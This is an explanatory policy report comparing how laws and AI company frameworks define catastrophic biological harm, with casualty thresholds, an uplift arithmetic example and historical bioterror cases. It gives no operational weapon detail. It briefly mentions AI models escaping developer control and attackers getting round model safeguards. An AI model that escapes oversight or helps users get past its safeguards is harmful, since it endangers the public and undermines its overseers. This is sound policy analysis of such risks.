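# How low-sophistication biological attacks should count toward catastrophic-risk thresholds

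## What is being decided, and the concepts it needs

A biological weapon uses a microbe or a toxin to cause illness or death. Nearly all governments have renounced such weapons by treaty, and attacks with them are rare. AI companies became concerned about them once chatbots could explain laboratory biology to anyone who asked, because someone planning an attack might get the same help. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, now publish safety frameworks. These policies name the dangers a company tests for and the steps it takes when a model comes close to posing them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research group GovAI, these voluntary frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

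Frameworks and laws both tie duties to "catastrophic" or "severe" harm, but they set the threshold at very different levels. Suppose a few people with little training and little money use a known, non-contagious agent in an attack that kills or seriously injures sixty people. If a frontier model gave them expert-level help, that is enough harm to count as catastrophic under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, which sets the threshold at more than fifty victims. Under OpenAI's own safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), severe harm begins at thousands of victims. Anthropic's equivalent, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no number in its general definition of "catastrophic risk". Anthropic uses the term for harms on the order of existential threats and, in a footnote, expressly declines to adopt any statute's meaning.

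Both companies are open about the mismatch and address the legal definition in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses a threshold close to California's and acknowledges that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. When it published that document in May, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

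So before an assessor can report whether a model poses catastrophic biological risk, someone has to decide whether attacks of this size count, singly or added together, and how much weight to give them. A low-sophistication, or crude, attack uses a known agent and is carried out by people with little specialist skill, money or equipment. A sophisticated attack needs scarce expertise, substantial resources or a newly designed agent.

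### Who decides, and what follows

In practice, the developer decides first. California law sets the amount of harm that makes a risk catastrophic, but it lets each large developer define the thresholds for judging its own models. Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimates that the law covers roughly five to eight companies. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees both. At Anthropic, specialists draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final call. The board and a separate oversight trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose.

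Regulators mostly get involved after a model is released, because California does not require developers to get permission first. Developers must publish a framework and follow it, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, so the fifty-victim threshold also determines which attacks developers must report on that ground.

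Outside evaluators have the least power over the decision. A large developer in California must disclose how much third parties took part in its assessments, but the law gives those third parties no veto. Anthropic commits to a full external review only if the oversight trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out a good deal. A disputed judgement about crude biological attacks would not trigger a review by itself.

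Setting the threshold too low burdens legitimate biologists for little gain in safety, while setting it too high means nobody tests for attacks that kill dozens. The burden comes from the restrictions that a threshold triggers. Once a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background towards a chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic's plan calls for filters on what the model will answer, controls on who may bypass them, and tighter security around the model's files. OpenAI withholds a model that reaches its "High" level until safeguards are in place, and at "Critical" it halts further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. Doubt can be enough to trigger such measures. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for hacking in a coming model.

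### Harm thresholds and capability thresholds

A harm threshold is the amount of death, injury or damage at which an event counts as catastrophic or severe. A capability threshold is the level of model ability at which a developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards. A model can cross a capability threshold in testing without anyone being harmed, and an attack that doesn't involve AI can still cross a harm threshold.

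A scenario connects the harm threshold to the capability threshold. A developer starts from a harm it wants to prevent, works out how an attacker might cause it, asks which steps a model could make easier, and sets the capability threshold at the level of ability that would matter. OpenAI's conditions for tracking a field of capability explicitly include a plausible threat model in that field that leads to severe harm. Raising the harm threshold can therefore exclude scenarios with dozens of victims before anyone has written a test for them.

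Low-sophistication attacks can still count toward a threshold, though. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns "novices" who use a model to create known biological or chemical threats, and the risk it identifies is an increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks. That comes close to describing crude attacks, yet the same document defines severe harm at a level that no single attack with dozens of victims would meet. Either OpenAI thinks a novice with a known agent could harm thousands of people, or it is counting many smaller attacks together, and an assessor applying the threshold would want to know which.

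The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) sorts thresholds by what they measure into four types, which the table follows. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The table's examples are invented, except for the one on computing power, which comes from SB 53.

| Type | What it fixes | Illustration | Trade-off |
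|---|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | A number for the likelihood or severity of harm | A one-in-a-thousand chance per year that the model contributes to an attack with more than fifty victims | Measures risk directly, but the estimates are too uncertain to apply reliably |
| Outcome threshold | A threat scenario, and how much the model could contribute to it | A beginner carries out an attack with a known agent by using the model | Ties the model to real harm, but complete and realistic scenarios are hard to define and test |
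| Capability threshold | An ability that matters to a threat scenario | The model gives a beginner laboratory advice as good as an expert's | Easier to measure than risk, but only an indirect sign of it |
| Compute threshold | The computing power that went into training | More than 10^26 operations | Simple to measure, but more computing does not always mean more danger |

Most companies use capability thresholds for biology, as a compromise between what they want to know and what they can measure. The Frontier Model Forum finds that these thresholds are slight variations on a single test: whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them. So the one capability threshold the industry agrees on concerns unskilled attackers, even if the harm definitions at the front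 of the same documents suggest otherwise. The agreement is loose, though, because nobody has defined "significantly".

California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't fit neatly into any row. It sets a number for severity, as a risk threshold might, but describes likelihood only as "foreseeable and material", so whoever applies it has to supply the probability. Outcome thresholds present a separate problem with crude attacks. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the test is whether a model could "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Read strictly, that test would exclude nearly every crude attack, because people have attempted such attacks without AI.

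A model can cross a capability threshold and still be deployed if its safeguards are good enough. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) separates "enabling capability thresholds", which mark the point where a model could be dangerous without further safeguards, from "acceptable training or deployment thresholds", which are used to judge whether the model is safe enough with safeguards in place. An announcement that a model has reached a company's biological threshold is usually a report of the model's capability, and the risk that remains after safeguards is judged separately.

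### Four dimensions of sophistication

"Sophisticated" conflates the attacker's skill, the resources behind the attack, the novelty of the agent, and the scale of delivery, all of which can vary separately.

Skill ranges from no scientific training to the knowledge of a handful of leading specialists. Anthropic has a capability threshold near each end. CB-1, for non-novel weapons, concerns people with roughly an undergraduate science degree. CB-2, for novel weapons, concerns a model that could replace one of the few hundred specialists whom a weapons team would otherwise have to recruit. Only CB-2 includes a reference to COVID-19 to indicate the scale of harm.

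"Resources" means money, equipment, time and helpers, which don't always go with skill. An earlier Anthropic threshold, which the Frontier Model Forum recorded in May 2025, assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year but no specialist expertise. Whether such an attacker's attack would be crude depends on how much funding the assessor assumes.

Novelty is the difference between an agent already known to science and one that somebody has designed. Microsoft and OpenAI ranked similar combinations of novelty and skill differently. Microsoft's framework, as of May 2025, put both a model that significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled actor with a known agent and a model that helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one in its top tier, "Critical". OpenAI put help for novices with known agents one tier below help for experts with new ones.

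Scale of delivery is the number of people an attack could expose, from the recipient of one envelope to a city. It gets the least attention, and company thresholds mostly cover it only with a verb such as "deploy" or "deliver". In *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, Jasper Götting of the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio says the operational side of bioweapons is less well understood, and most AI evaluations concentrate on designing and producing a pathogen.

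The death toll is deliberately not one of the four. It depends partly on sophistication, but also on chance, how soon doctors recognise the disease, and what treatment is available. An assessor who infers sophistication from the death toll will therefore underrate advanced attacks that fail and overrate crude attacks that kill people.

### "Anthrax" is an agent, not a level of sophistication

Discussions of crude attacks often use anthrax as shorthand for the whole category. The history does not support that. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax bacteria in Tokyo and caused no known case of disease. The attack failed, but the cult had considerable money and several members with scientific training, so it sits awkwardly under a definition that requires little of either. (Its better-known attack, on the Tokyo subway in 1995, used sarin, which is a chemical. It is evidence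 about the cult and not about anthrax.)

Transformer describes the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, as the deadliest bioweapon attack in modern US history. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, but he died before any trial and some scientists still question the finding. If the FBI is right, the attacker had rare skill and the resources of a government institute, but used the post to deliver the anthrax. The military anthrax programmes that the United States and the Soviet Union ran during the Cold War went much further, with large specialist staffs and delivery on the scale of war.

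All of these involved the same non-contagious agent, but skill, resources and delivery varied across the full range. Describing a scenario as "an anthrax attack" therefore specifies how novel the agent is, but very little about the skill, resources or delivery involved.

The phrase "readily available" is also ambiguous. Anthrax bacteria exist outside state arsenals, and laboratories in many countries study them. They are also legally controlled. In the United States, a laboratory must register with the federal government, and its staff must pass a security check, before it may hold them. People who call the agent available tend to mean that it exists in many places. Those who object tend to mean that an unauthorised person can't lawfully have it, or that turning it into a weapon takes much more than having it.

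More general claims differ in the same way. CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, holds that biological harm is already possible without AI, even for non-experts. The Frontier Model Forum points out that someone who has the information may still need a laboratory and dangerous materials. Both can be true, because harm can be possible without AI and still be hard to cause. It is better for an assessment to state whose access it assumes and which controls it expects to hold than to use the adjective.

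### Contagion, baseline, uplift and risk

A contagious agent such as smallpox spreads from person to person, so one infected traveller can start an outbreak in another country. A non-contagious agent such as anthrax almost never does, so the number of people exposed in the attack limits the number of victims. Pandemic potential is the ability to spread from person to person far beyond the people first exposed. It is separate from sophistication. Transformer reports that in 1763 the British commander Jeffery Amherst plotted to spread smallpox among Native Americans, long before anyone knew what a virus was.

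The baseline is what an attacker could do without the AI model under assessment. If the model gives an explanation that a student could find in a library book, that explanation belongs to the baseline. SB 53 has a similar rule, which excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of the same general kind.

Companies disagree about whether the baseline should move. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline for novel weapons. Microsoft and Amazon compare theirs with whatever is available now. A fixed year keeps the comparison consistent, but over time it becomes less like the world in which an attacker would act. A moving baseline can allow what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep", where each new model adds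 a little risk, no single increase looks significant, and the total keeps growing.

Uplift is how much the model changes the attacker's chance of success, or the harm done, relative to the baseline. If 5 in 100 attempts would succeed without the model and 10 in 100 with it, the uplift is five percentage points. This is also a doubling, which sounds much more alarming, so an assessment should give both figures.

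Risk combines how likely something is with how bad it would be. The usual summary is expected harm, which multiplies the harm of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

expected harm = (p₁ × h₁) + (p₂ × h₂) + …

A one-in-a-hundred chance of a hundred deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both have an expected harm of one death. Likelihood here includes the chance that anyone attempts an attack. Transformer notes that the United States alone trains nearly 10,000 new PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences each year while attacks remain extremely rare, which suggests that a lack of skill is not the only thing preventing them.

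The choice of threshold matters so much for crude attacks because a model can raise their expected harm without any single attack reaching the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone attempts a crude attack every five years, that one attempt in twenty succeeds, and that each success harms forty people. The expected harm is 0.2 × 0.05 × 40, or 0.4 victims a year. A model that raises the success rate to one in ten doubles the expected harm to 0.8, but each successful attack still harms fewer people than California's threshold of fifty.

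## Choosing a definition of catastrophic harm

California's law sets the definition of catastrophic harm for developers that must comply with it. Other companies have some freedom to choose a definition when they write their own frameworks, and outside evaluators choose one, often without noticing, when they decide which attack scenarios to test. The main texts differ on how many people must be hurt, what kind of financial loss counts, whether the harm must come from one event, and how much the AI model must contribute.

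### What the laws and frameworks contain

Three American states share what is effectively one definition. SB 53, whose full text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury for more than fifty people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have played a listed part in that incident. For biological attacks, the part is expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon. (The other listed parts are cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and escaping the control of its developer or user.)

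The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats this definition almost word for word. In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments that brought the law closer to California's, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026), and enforcement starts in January 2027. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reported in July that Governor JB Pritzker had signed Senate Bill 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The text that the state Senate passed has the same definition. The law takes effect in January 2027, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that some duties do not begin until 2028.

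The states differ more on how quickly developers must report an incident. New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours of the developer having good reason to believe an incident has happened, while California allows 15 days.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) addresses "systemic risk" and sets no casualty figure. The EU's AI Act uses that term for large-scale effects of the most capable general-purpose models on things like public health, safety and fundamental rights. Companies that sign the code must always assess whether a model could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, including by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors.

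OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to "severe" harm without giving a number. Its first threshold covering biological weapons is met when a model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale.

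Public health researchers have their own definition, which is older than all of these. In 2017 Monica Schoch-Spana and colleagues defined "global catastrophic biological risks". The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security presented this as the first attempt to define the category (*Center for Health Security publishes first working definition*, 2017). *For the Good of the Globe*, a paper on states' moral reasons to reduce such risks, quotes the core of the definition, a "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that governments and the private sector could not control even by acting together. The definition has no minimum death toll and covers natural, accidental and deliberate disasters.

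The table puts these next to Anthropic's definitions, which need more explanation and get it below.

| Definition | Deaths or injuries | Money | Must it be a single incident? | The AI model's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, counted together | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss, excluding falls in share value | Yes | Must materially contribute; for a weapon, by expert-level help |
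| EU code of practice | No number | No number | No such clause | Risk must stem from the capabilities of the most capable models |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | No such clause | Must make possible something that 2021 tools did not |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | "Severe", no number | No number | No such clause | Must add to expected harm |
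| Anthropic, general definition | Existential threats or global destabilisation, no number | No number | No such clause | Risk must come from advanced AI |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages", no number | No number | No such clause | Must significantly help people with a basic technical background |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse | Part of the same comparison | No such clause | Must replace scarce expertise |
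| Schoch-Spana and colleagues | Beyond collective control, no number | No number | No such clause | None required |

*For the Good of the Globe* cites a World Health Organization estimate of around fifteen million excess deaths associated with COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. That is about 300,000 times the number of victims in the state laws' definitions. Definitions this far apart serve different purposes, so it would be a mistake to average them or to look for the correct one.

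Legislators halved SB 53's threshold for catastrophic harm while the bill was in progress. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of an early draft gives the threshold as more than 100 people, while an Assembly analysis of a later draft gives it as more than fifty. It is therefore safer to treat the figure of fifty as a political settlement than as a finding about where harm becomes catastrophic.

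California has no routine process for revisiting its definition of "catastrophic risk" either. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to some of the law's definitions every year. However, the definitions listed on the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page concern which models and developers the law covers, and the list in the statute does not include "catastrophic risk". New York and Illinois have more room to revise their definitions, because their agencies' annual reports must include any recommended changes to the law as a whole.

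### Anthropic's two meanings of "catastrophic"

Anthropic's policy and its compliance documents use "catastrophic" in different senses. Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since July 2026, uses the plain meaning and gives "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as one example. Statutory numbers belong in the compliance documents. Anthropic says it keeps these numbers out of the policy so that the policy stays focused on the risks it ranks highest and doesn't have to expand with every new obligation.

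That is reasonable for a company subject to the laws of several legislatures, but it means that two documents written in good faith can reach opposite conclusions about the same attack. One of Anthropic's Risk Reports could find that crude attacks pose little catastrophic risk in the policy's sense, while a compliance document treats an attack with sixty victims as a catastrophic risk under California's SB 53. Developers also have a legal reason to specify which sense they mean, because SB 53 forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, although it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

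Anthropic recommends a much lower threshold for law than it uses in its own policy. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a set of proposals mainly for the US federal government, recommends a legal definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's SB 53. The proposed wording covers a material contribution to "significant death, injury, or damage". It omits SB 53's numerical threshold and single-incident clause, and a footnote refers to the SB 53 definition instead.

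CB-1, one of the two capability thresholds for weapons, concerns known weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". It has no number or footnote to indicate the scale of those damages.

If "catastrophic" in CB-1 has the policy's general meaning, the threshold covers only known weapons that could destabilise the world, which excludes almost every crude attack with a non-contagious agent. If the word is used more loosely there, an attack that kills hundreds of people might count. The text gives some support to the looser reading. The comparison with COVID-19 is attached only to CB-2, though Anthropic could easily have attached it to both thresholds. "Serious potential" also describes the weapon rather than a particular attack, so an agent capable of mass casualties might qualify even if a clumsy attacker would probably hurt only a few people with it. However, the footnote on plain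 meaning applies to "catastrophic risk" as used in the policy generally, which includes CB-1. The looser reading seems more likely, because under the strict one a threshold about people with undergraduate degrees would cover very little. Anthropic could resolve the ambiguity by stating which meaning it intends in CB-1.

CB-2 is clearer about scale. It concerns novel weapons with the potential for events whose consequences are "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". "Consequences" is broader than deaths, so the comparison includes economic and social damage. The comparison fits contagious agents much better than chemical weapons, which CB-2 also covers but which do not spread from person to person. Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold in May 2026 to make it "better track the threat model of concern", according to the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026). Assessments of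 CB-2 written before then may therefore have used a slightly different threshold.

### Deaths and injuries

The state laws count deaths and serious injuries equally toward a single total. This matters for biological attacks, which may make many more people ill than they kill. Suppose an attack killed three people, put 60 in hospital who later recovered, and left 700 ill at home for a few days. The total would be three under a definition based on deaths and probably 63 under the state laws, which is over the threshold. If every illness counted, it would be 763.

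SB 53 does not define "serious injury". An infection that puts someone in hospital probably qualifies. It is less clear whether to count people who take a long course of preventive medicine and never fall ill, or people who develop lasting symptoms months later. These decisions could determine whether an attack near the threshold meets it. Assessors should state which injuries they count as serious and report deaths separately, so that readers who disagree can recalculate the total.

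The laws also define a risk, so nobody has to have been hurt yet. The test is how bad an attack could foreseeably be, and the average outcome can be a poor guide to that. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that of every hundred attempts at some crude attack, ninety harm nobody, eight harm ten people each, and two harm eighty people each. The average is 2.4 victims per attempt, far below the threshold of fifty, but two attempts in a hundred would exceed it. An assessor who reports only the average leaves out that 2% chance, which anyone would need to know to judge whether the risk is "material".

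### Property damage and economic loss

The $1 billion threshold in the state laws applies to property, tangible or intangible. It excludes any fall in share prices, including one caused by panic after an attack. The laws do not mention medical costs, lost wages or lost trade, which could easily make up most of the cost of a biological attack because such an attack does not destroy buildings.

Suppose an attack injures twenty people and contaminates several buildings. Cleaning and replacing the buildings costs $300 million, and nearby businesses lose $900 million in trade while the area is closed. The economic damage is $1.2 billion, but the property damage is $300 million, well under the threshold, unless a court decides that a building nobody can enter is "lost" while it stays closed. The California State Assembly analysis records that the early draft of SB 53 referred to damage to "rights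 in money or property", which might have covered more of the lost trade. The final version refers only to property.

OpenAI's framework includes economic damage of any kind, which suits biological attacks better, but a crude attack would have great difficulty reaching the damage threshold. A pandemic could reach it. Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023), in *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, put the economic losses from COVID-19 in the trillions of dollars.

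The casualty and property thresholds also apply separately, so an attack qualifies only if it meets at least one of them in full. An attack that seriously injures forty people and destroys $900 million in property meets neither, even though most people would think it worse than one that seriously injures fifty-one people and destroys nothing. The state laws do not adjust the billion dollars for inflation, so the property threshold will slowly fall in real terms while the casualty threshold stays the same.

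### One attack or many

The single-incident clause probably excludes more crude attacks from the state definitions than the numerical threshold does. None of the three laws defines "incident".

Suppose one person makes six attacks over two months and seriously injures ten people each time. The campaign passes the fifty-victim threshold if it counts as one incident with sixty victims, but not if each attack is a separate incident. The definition also describes the incident as one "involving a frontier model" that provides expert-level assistance, so the incident could instead be the episode in which the model helped, with the harm from all six attacks attributed to it. A court might accept either reading that combines the attacks when one person carried out all of them.

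Six attacks by strangers would be harder to combine into one incident, because the attacks would have only the model in common, and perhaps the method of getting round its safeguards. A lawyer could argue that one flaw in the safeguards is one incident, but the rest of the law suggests that legislators were thinking of separate events. In all three states, for example, a report must include the date of the incident.

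The clause is useful because without it, every successful model might count as a catastrophic risk for as long as it was on the market, and the definition would no longer distinguish between them. Hundreds of millions of people may use a popular model, and over several years it could contribute in small ways to more than fifty unrelated injuries. But the clause also means that a rise in the number of small attacks does not count under the state definitions.

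Company frameworks are more open to adding attacks together, though none includes a method for doing so. OpenAI's threshold for novices refers to the frequency of attacks. Google DeepMind uses expected harm, which rises with the number of attempts. Anthropic's position is less clear. In a 2025 note on the forerunner of CB-1, Anthropic described threat models in which "large numbers of users" have access to a model without safeguards. It may have been worried about many attacks, or that with enough users, one of them would likely carry out a large attack.

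Anyone who counts attacks together has to choose a period and a rule for which attacks to include. Ten victims a month is 120 a year and 600 over five years, so almost any steady rate of harm will exceed a fixed threshold if the period is long enough. A total is therefore meaningless without its period. The size of the largest single attack should appear beside the total, because applying a law with a single-incident clause requires that figure.

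### Local damage and lasting global damage

A count of victims does not distinguish 51 injuries in one town from the first 51 in a growing pandemic. Schoch-Spana and colleagues separate the two cases by whether anyone can bring the event under control. The authorities can usually contain an attack with a non-contagious agent, however terrible, by treating the people exposed and cleaning the site.

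Some later writers set the threshold higher. Yassif and colleagues at the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative define the category as events that could severely damage human civilisation and might jeopardise its long-term survival, and they call COVID-19 a "warning shot". *No Place to Hide?*, a study of how different regions would cope with global catastrophes, describes disruption across continents and direct deaths in the tens to hundreds of millions or more, followed by further deaths as health systems, supply chains and food distribution break down. COVID-19, which Anthropic uses as the minimum for CB-2, might be too small to count on that view.

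The control test has a weakness that a count of victims doesn't have, because whether an outbreak gets out of control depends partly on the response. *For the Good of the Globe* attributes some of the harm from COVID-19 to poor international coordination. The same release of the same agent could become a global catastrophe or a contained emergency, depending on how prepared governments are that year. A developer assessing a model would therefore have to predict how well the world's health ministries will perform, which is hard for an AI company to do.

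Four invented cases show how the definitions come apart. In each, assume that the model gave expert-level help and made a material difference.

| Invented case | State laws | OpenAI's "severe harm" | Anthropic's general definition | Global catastrophic biological risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One crude attack seriously injures 60 people | Yes | No | No | No |
| Twelve crude attacks by strangers in one year seriously injure 10 people each | Probably not | No | No | No |
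| An outbreak kills 5,000 people in one region before the authorities contain it | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| A pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 | Yes | Yes | Probably | Disputed |

The second case has twice as many victims as the first, but it is the only one of the four that probably meets none of the definitions. An assessor who applies any of them unadjusted will miss it.

### The case for a low threshold

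A regulator, a judge and a developer's own lawyers can mostly agree on whether an attack caused more than 50 casualties, which they could not do with "fundamental destabilization of global systems". This was part of California's reasoning. The findings in SB 53 state that major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily but that their reporting is not always consistent or sufficient, and they call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". A number in a statute also prevents a developer from deciding what "catastrophic" means after it has seen its test results.

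From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Latham & Watkins describes this requirement as having no equivalent in California or New York. An auditor can verify that a company assessed scenarios with more than fifty victims, but it is much less obvious how they would verify that it had considered every threat to civilisation.

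The count matters only once someone has decided that the risk was foreseeable and material, that the model gave expert-level help, and that its contribution was also material. For crude attacks, the biggest obstacle may be the exclusion for publicly accessible information. Much has been published about known agents, so a developer can argue that its model only repeated what was already in print. The counterargument is that the exclusion covers information in a "substantially similar form", and answering a beginner's questions one after another is quite different from providing a collection of journal articles. The laws do not specify how far the exclusion extends to that kind of help. New York's law also expressly lets a developer argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm.

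The other main argument for a low threshold is that it gives early warning. Events that kill millions are so rare that a reporting system limited to them might record nothing for decades, and its first report would come too late to prevent the harm. Smaller attacks happen more often and could reveal a failing safeguard while there is still time to fix it.

Even fifty may be too high for this purpose. An attack that could have injured hundreds of people might injure only twelve. Developers must report harm that results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and it is unclear whether that risk has materialised when an attack mostly fails. One could argue that it has, because the danger was foreseeable and part of it came about. A developer's lawyers would prefer to argue that an attack with fewer than fifty-one victims is not a catastrophe and need not be reported on that ground.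 But a regulator would want to hear about such near misses to learn about safeguards. The EU's rules are stricter because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes the death of one person.

### The case for a high threshold

When the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security announced its definition of global catastrophic biological risks, it argued that these risks had received too little research for the harm they could do, and that a shared definition would help direct effort and money towards them. If "catastrophic" also covers an attack that one city's hospitals can cope with, the few specialists who could be working on the larger risks may spend their time on smaller scenarios, which are more familiar and easier to imagine and test.

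A stronger reason is that some harm cannot be undone. After an attack with sixty victims, a country can treat the survivors, find the attacker and improve its defences. The deaths are permanent, but the institutions that prevent the next attack remain. Damage on the scale that Yassif and colleagues describe could destroy those institutions too, and there might be no later chance to correct a mistake. On this argument, a definition that only counts victims leaves out whether a society can recover.

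A high threshold also has drawbacks, mostly for assessing crude attacks. It gives evaluators little to measure before a catastrophe happens. It leaves the judgement with the company, because an outsider can rarely prove that a model does or doesn't threaten civilisation. It may also mean that a team that sensibly starts with pandemics never gets round to smaller attacks.

How much these drawbacks matter depends on what happens when a model is found to pose a catastrophic risk. Under the state laws, the consequences are fairly light. Apart from the duties to publish and report, developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. A low threshold is easy to defend under these laws because the paperwork from a false alarm is minor compared with the deaths that could follow a missed warning.

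The same definition would have much greater consequences under the proposals in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*. One option it gives Congress would let a government agency act when a developer's models, even with safeguards, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Under SB 53's definition, a credible risk of one crude attack with fifty-one victims might be enough for the agency to act. Congress might decide that it should be, but that would be a far bigger decision than California's choice of fifty as the threshold for disclosure.

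## Estimating how much harm crude attacks do

Judging whether a crude attack could plausibly injure fifty-one people depends partly on historical evidence, and there is very little of it. Assessors mostly refer to four cases: a mass food poisoning in Oregon in 1984, Aum Shinrikyo's anthrax attempt in Tokyo in 1993, the American anthrax letters of 2001, and an accident at a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979.

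Only the Oregon case fits the definition of a crude attack reasonably well. Sverdlovsk wasn't an attack. Aum Shinrikyo and the sender of the letters, if the FBI is right about him, both had more skill or money than a crude attacker would.

### Four cases and their outcomes

In September and October 1984, members of a religious commune in rural Oregon contaminated food with salmonella at ten restaurants in The Dalles, a nearby town. They were testing whether they could make enough residents too ill to vote in a county election. *A Large Community Outbreak of Salmonellosis* (Török et al., 1997) reports that 751 people fell ill, in two waves. Hospitals admitted 45 of them, and nobody died. Health officials first suspected poor hygiene among restaurant staff. They learned the real cause about a year later, when the commune was falling apart and the police were investigating it.

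Aum Shinrikyo's release of *Bacillus anthracis* in Tokyo in 1993 led to complaints about a smell but no known illness. The authorities learned what the cult had released only after its 1995 sarin attack on the subway, when members began to confess. Hiroshi Takahashi and colleagues (2004) report in *Bacillus anthracis Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* that a later search for patients whom doctors might have missed found none.

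The 2001 anthrax letters are the best documented of the four attacks. Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues (2002), in *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001*, counted 22 cases. Eleven people had the inhaled form, and five of them died. The other eleven had the skin form, and all survived. Few of the victims were the people named on the envelopes. Twelve handled mail for a living, and the others included a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut and a seven-month-old baby who had visited a television network.

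Some later publications give a total lower than 22. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, attribute 17 infections to the letters, five of them fatal. Security Magazine's *White Powder Threats Continue to Today* (2012) reports five people killed and 17 others sickened, which adds up to 22. Seventeen therefore seems to be the number of survivors, so using it as the total would leave out the five people who died.

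Anthrax spores escaped from a laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, in April 1979. Soviet officials blamed the resulting deaths on contaminated meat, but Matthew Meselson and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, traced the outbreak to the laboratory and counted at least 66 deaths. The true number may be higher because Soviet authorities had confiscated hospital records.

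### How the definitions treat each case

The table applies the definitions of catastrophic harm to the actual harm in each case. It leaves out the conditions about an AI model's contribution because none of the cases involved an AI model.

| Definition | Oregon, 1984 | Tokyo, 1993 | Letters, 2001 | Sverdlovsk, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Known harm* | *751 ill, 45 of them in hospital; no deaths* | *None* | *5 deaths, 17 survivors* | *At least 66 deaths* |
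| SB 53, RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Close call | No | No on casualties; close call on cost | Yes |
| EU code of practice | No number to apply | No number to apply | No number to apply | No number to apply |
| OpenAI, severe harm | No | No | No | No |
| Google DeepMind, "severe" harm | No number to apply | No number to apply | No number to apply | No number to apply |
| Anthropic, general definition | No | No | No | No |
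| Anthropic, CB-1 | Doubtful | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | No | No | No | No |
| Global catastrophic biological risk | No | No | No | No |

No case comes near the higher thresholds. The worst killed fewer than a hundred people, and in each case the authorities or the limits of the disease ended the harm. Another reason the cases don't meet CB-2 is that all the agents were already known.

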